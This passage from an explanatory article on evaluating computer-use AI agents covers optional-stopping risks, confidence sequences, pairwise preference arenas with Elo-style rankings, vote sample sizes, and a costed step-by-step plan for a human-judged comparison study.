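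### Why checking repeatedly needs a rule set in advance

Huang's replay measures what partial results would have shown, but it isn't a stopping rule for a live study. A team that checks its results every few tasks and stops as soon as p falls below .05 is more likely to get a significant result by chance. If two agents are equally good, a team that makes five evenly spaced checks will find a "significant" difference about 14% of the time.

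Ameur and colleagues simulated an extreme case with 200 evaluations, each checked after every one of 3,000 runs. An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true value 95% of the time at any one check, but it contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the evaluations.

The simplest protection is to plan a few checks beforehand and divide the 5% among them. With five checks, the team stops early only if p is below .01. Alternatively, the team can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value at least 95% of the time. It can then check the results at any time and stop for any reason. In the same simulation, every interval in the sequence contained the true value in 99.5% of evaluations, but the intervals were wider, so the team needs more data to reach a conclusion.

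The guarantee also requires independently drawn tasks and an agent that doesn't change during the test. Tasks aren't drawn independently if the test uses most of a small benchmark or if the benchmark has many tasks per app. Two or three planned checks are more practical for a human-judged study of a few hundred tasks.

### What do users' preferences add?

Annotators can also compare two runs directly instead of judging each one. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a website where people do this with their own tasks. A user chooses Windows or Ubuntu, sets up the desktop, for example by uploading a file, and writes an instruction. Two unnamed agents then attempt it at the same time on identical virtual machines. The user watches both recordings, chooses the better run or declares a tie, and marks whether each agent succeeded.

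The researchers collected 3,418 votes and kept 2,201 after removing invalid submissions and very weak agents. The votes came from 1,058 people, most of them paid participants, and covered 12 agents. A statistical model turned them into a ranking by giving each agent a strength, β, that best explains who beat whom:

probability that A beats B = exp(β of A) / ( exp(β of A) + exp(β of B) )

Users preferred agents mainly for succeeding at the task. When both agents succeeded, users did not consistently favor the faster one or the one that took fewer steps. Preferences also depended on things that a success rate doesn't measure. Users sometimes preferred an agent that failed if it had understood the request, made progress and tried to correct its mistakes. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. OpenAI's Operator ranked above CoAct-1,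 an agent that can also write code, although users marked Operator's runs as correct less often (37.4% compared with 41.8%).

A user's preference between two agents can distinguish them even when both succeed or both fail at a task, which a comparison of success rates can't do. Because every user brings a new task, users' votes also cover far more kinds of task than a fixed benchmark. Users know what they meant by a vague instruction, while a hired annotator has to guess.

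The drawback is that preferences don't directly measure whether an agent finishes more tasks. A developer who wants to know that could be misled if users prefer an agent because it is more polite when it fails. Users can also judge only what they see. The researchers report that CoAct-1's tools sometimes caused errors that did not appear in the recording. If such an error leaves the screen looking right, the vote will wrongly favor the agent.

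Comparing agents by votes also takes large samples. The paper measures agents' strength in Elo points and reports more than 90% power to detect a 50-point difference with over 200 votes per pair of agents. A 50-point lead means winning about 57% of the time, and a simple test on one pair would need about 380 votes to detect that with 80% power. The 2,201 votes average about 33 for each of the 66 pairs. The ranking model helps by using indirect comparisons, such as estimating how A would do against B from their results against C. Even so, the votes are better at separating strong agents from weak ones than at ranking agents of similar strength.

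Model judges can supplement human votes as well as human verdicts. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the correction method to rankings in which earlier votes influence which pair people compare next. An arena could then concentrate its votes on closely matched agents.

### Planning a study

A developer can combine these methods into a short plan. The example compares an old and a new version of an agent, using the earlier price of $1.67 per verdict and assuming each agent run costs $1.

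1. **Choose the smallest gain that would matter.** If the developer would adopt the new version only for an improvement of 10 points, the study should be able to detect 10 points. With 10% errors each way, annotators would measure that as 8.
2. **Estimate discordance in a pilot.** Suppose one annotator judges both versions on 40 randomly chosen tasks and their verdicts differ on 12 of them, or 30%. The 95% interval is wide, from 18% to 45%. If the developer looks only at how many tasks differ, and not at which version is ahead, the pilot tasks can also count toward the main study.
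3. **Compute the number of tasks.** The earlier formula gives 7.85 × (0.30 − 0.08²) / 0.08², or about 360 tasks. If the true discordance is 45%, it would take about 545. Tasks should come from as many apps as possible.
4. **Price it.** Judging two agents on 360 tasks takes 720 verdicts, which is 60 hours or $1,200, and the runs add $720. A developer with only $1,000 could afford about 187 tasks, enough to detect a true gain of about 14 points. It is better to learn this before the study than to report "no significant difference" afterwards. The choice is then to find more money, score partial completion, use a model judge with random human checks, or accept that the study can only detect a large gain.
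5. **Write down the rules.** These include the main outcome, the order of the tasks, the number of planned checks and what would justify stopping. Annotators should judge the runs in random order without knowing which version produced them.
6. **Publish the outcome of every task.** The file should list each task and its app, each agent's result on each run, every annotator's verdict and any model verdict. If people judged only some of the runs, it should also give the chance that each run had of being chosen. Other researchers can then repeat the paired test, estimate discordance for their own studies without a pilot, and add new tasks to the old ones instead of starting again.
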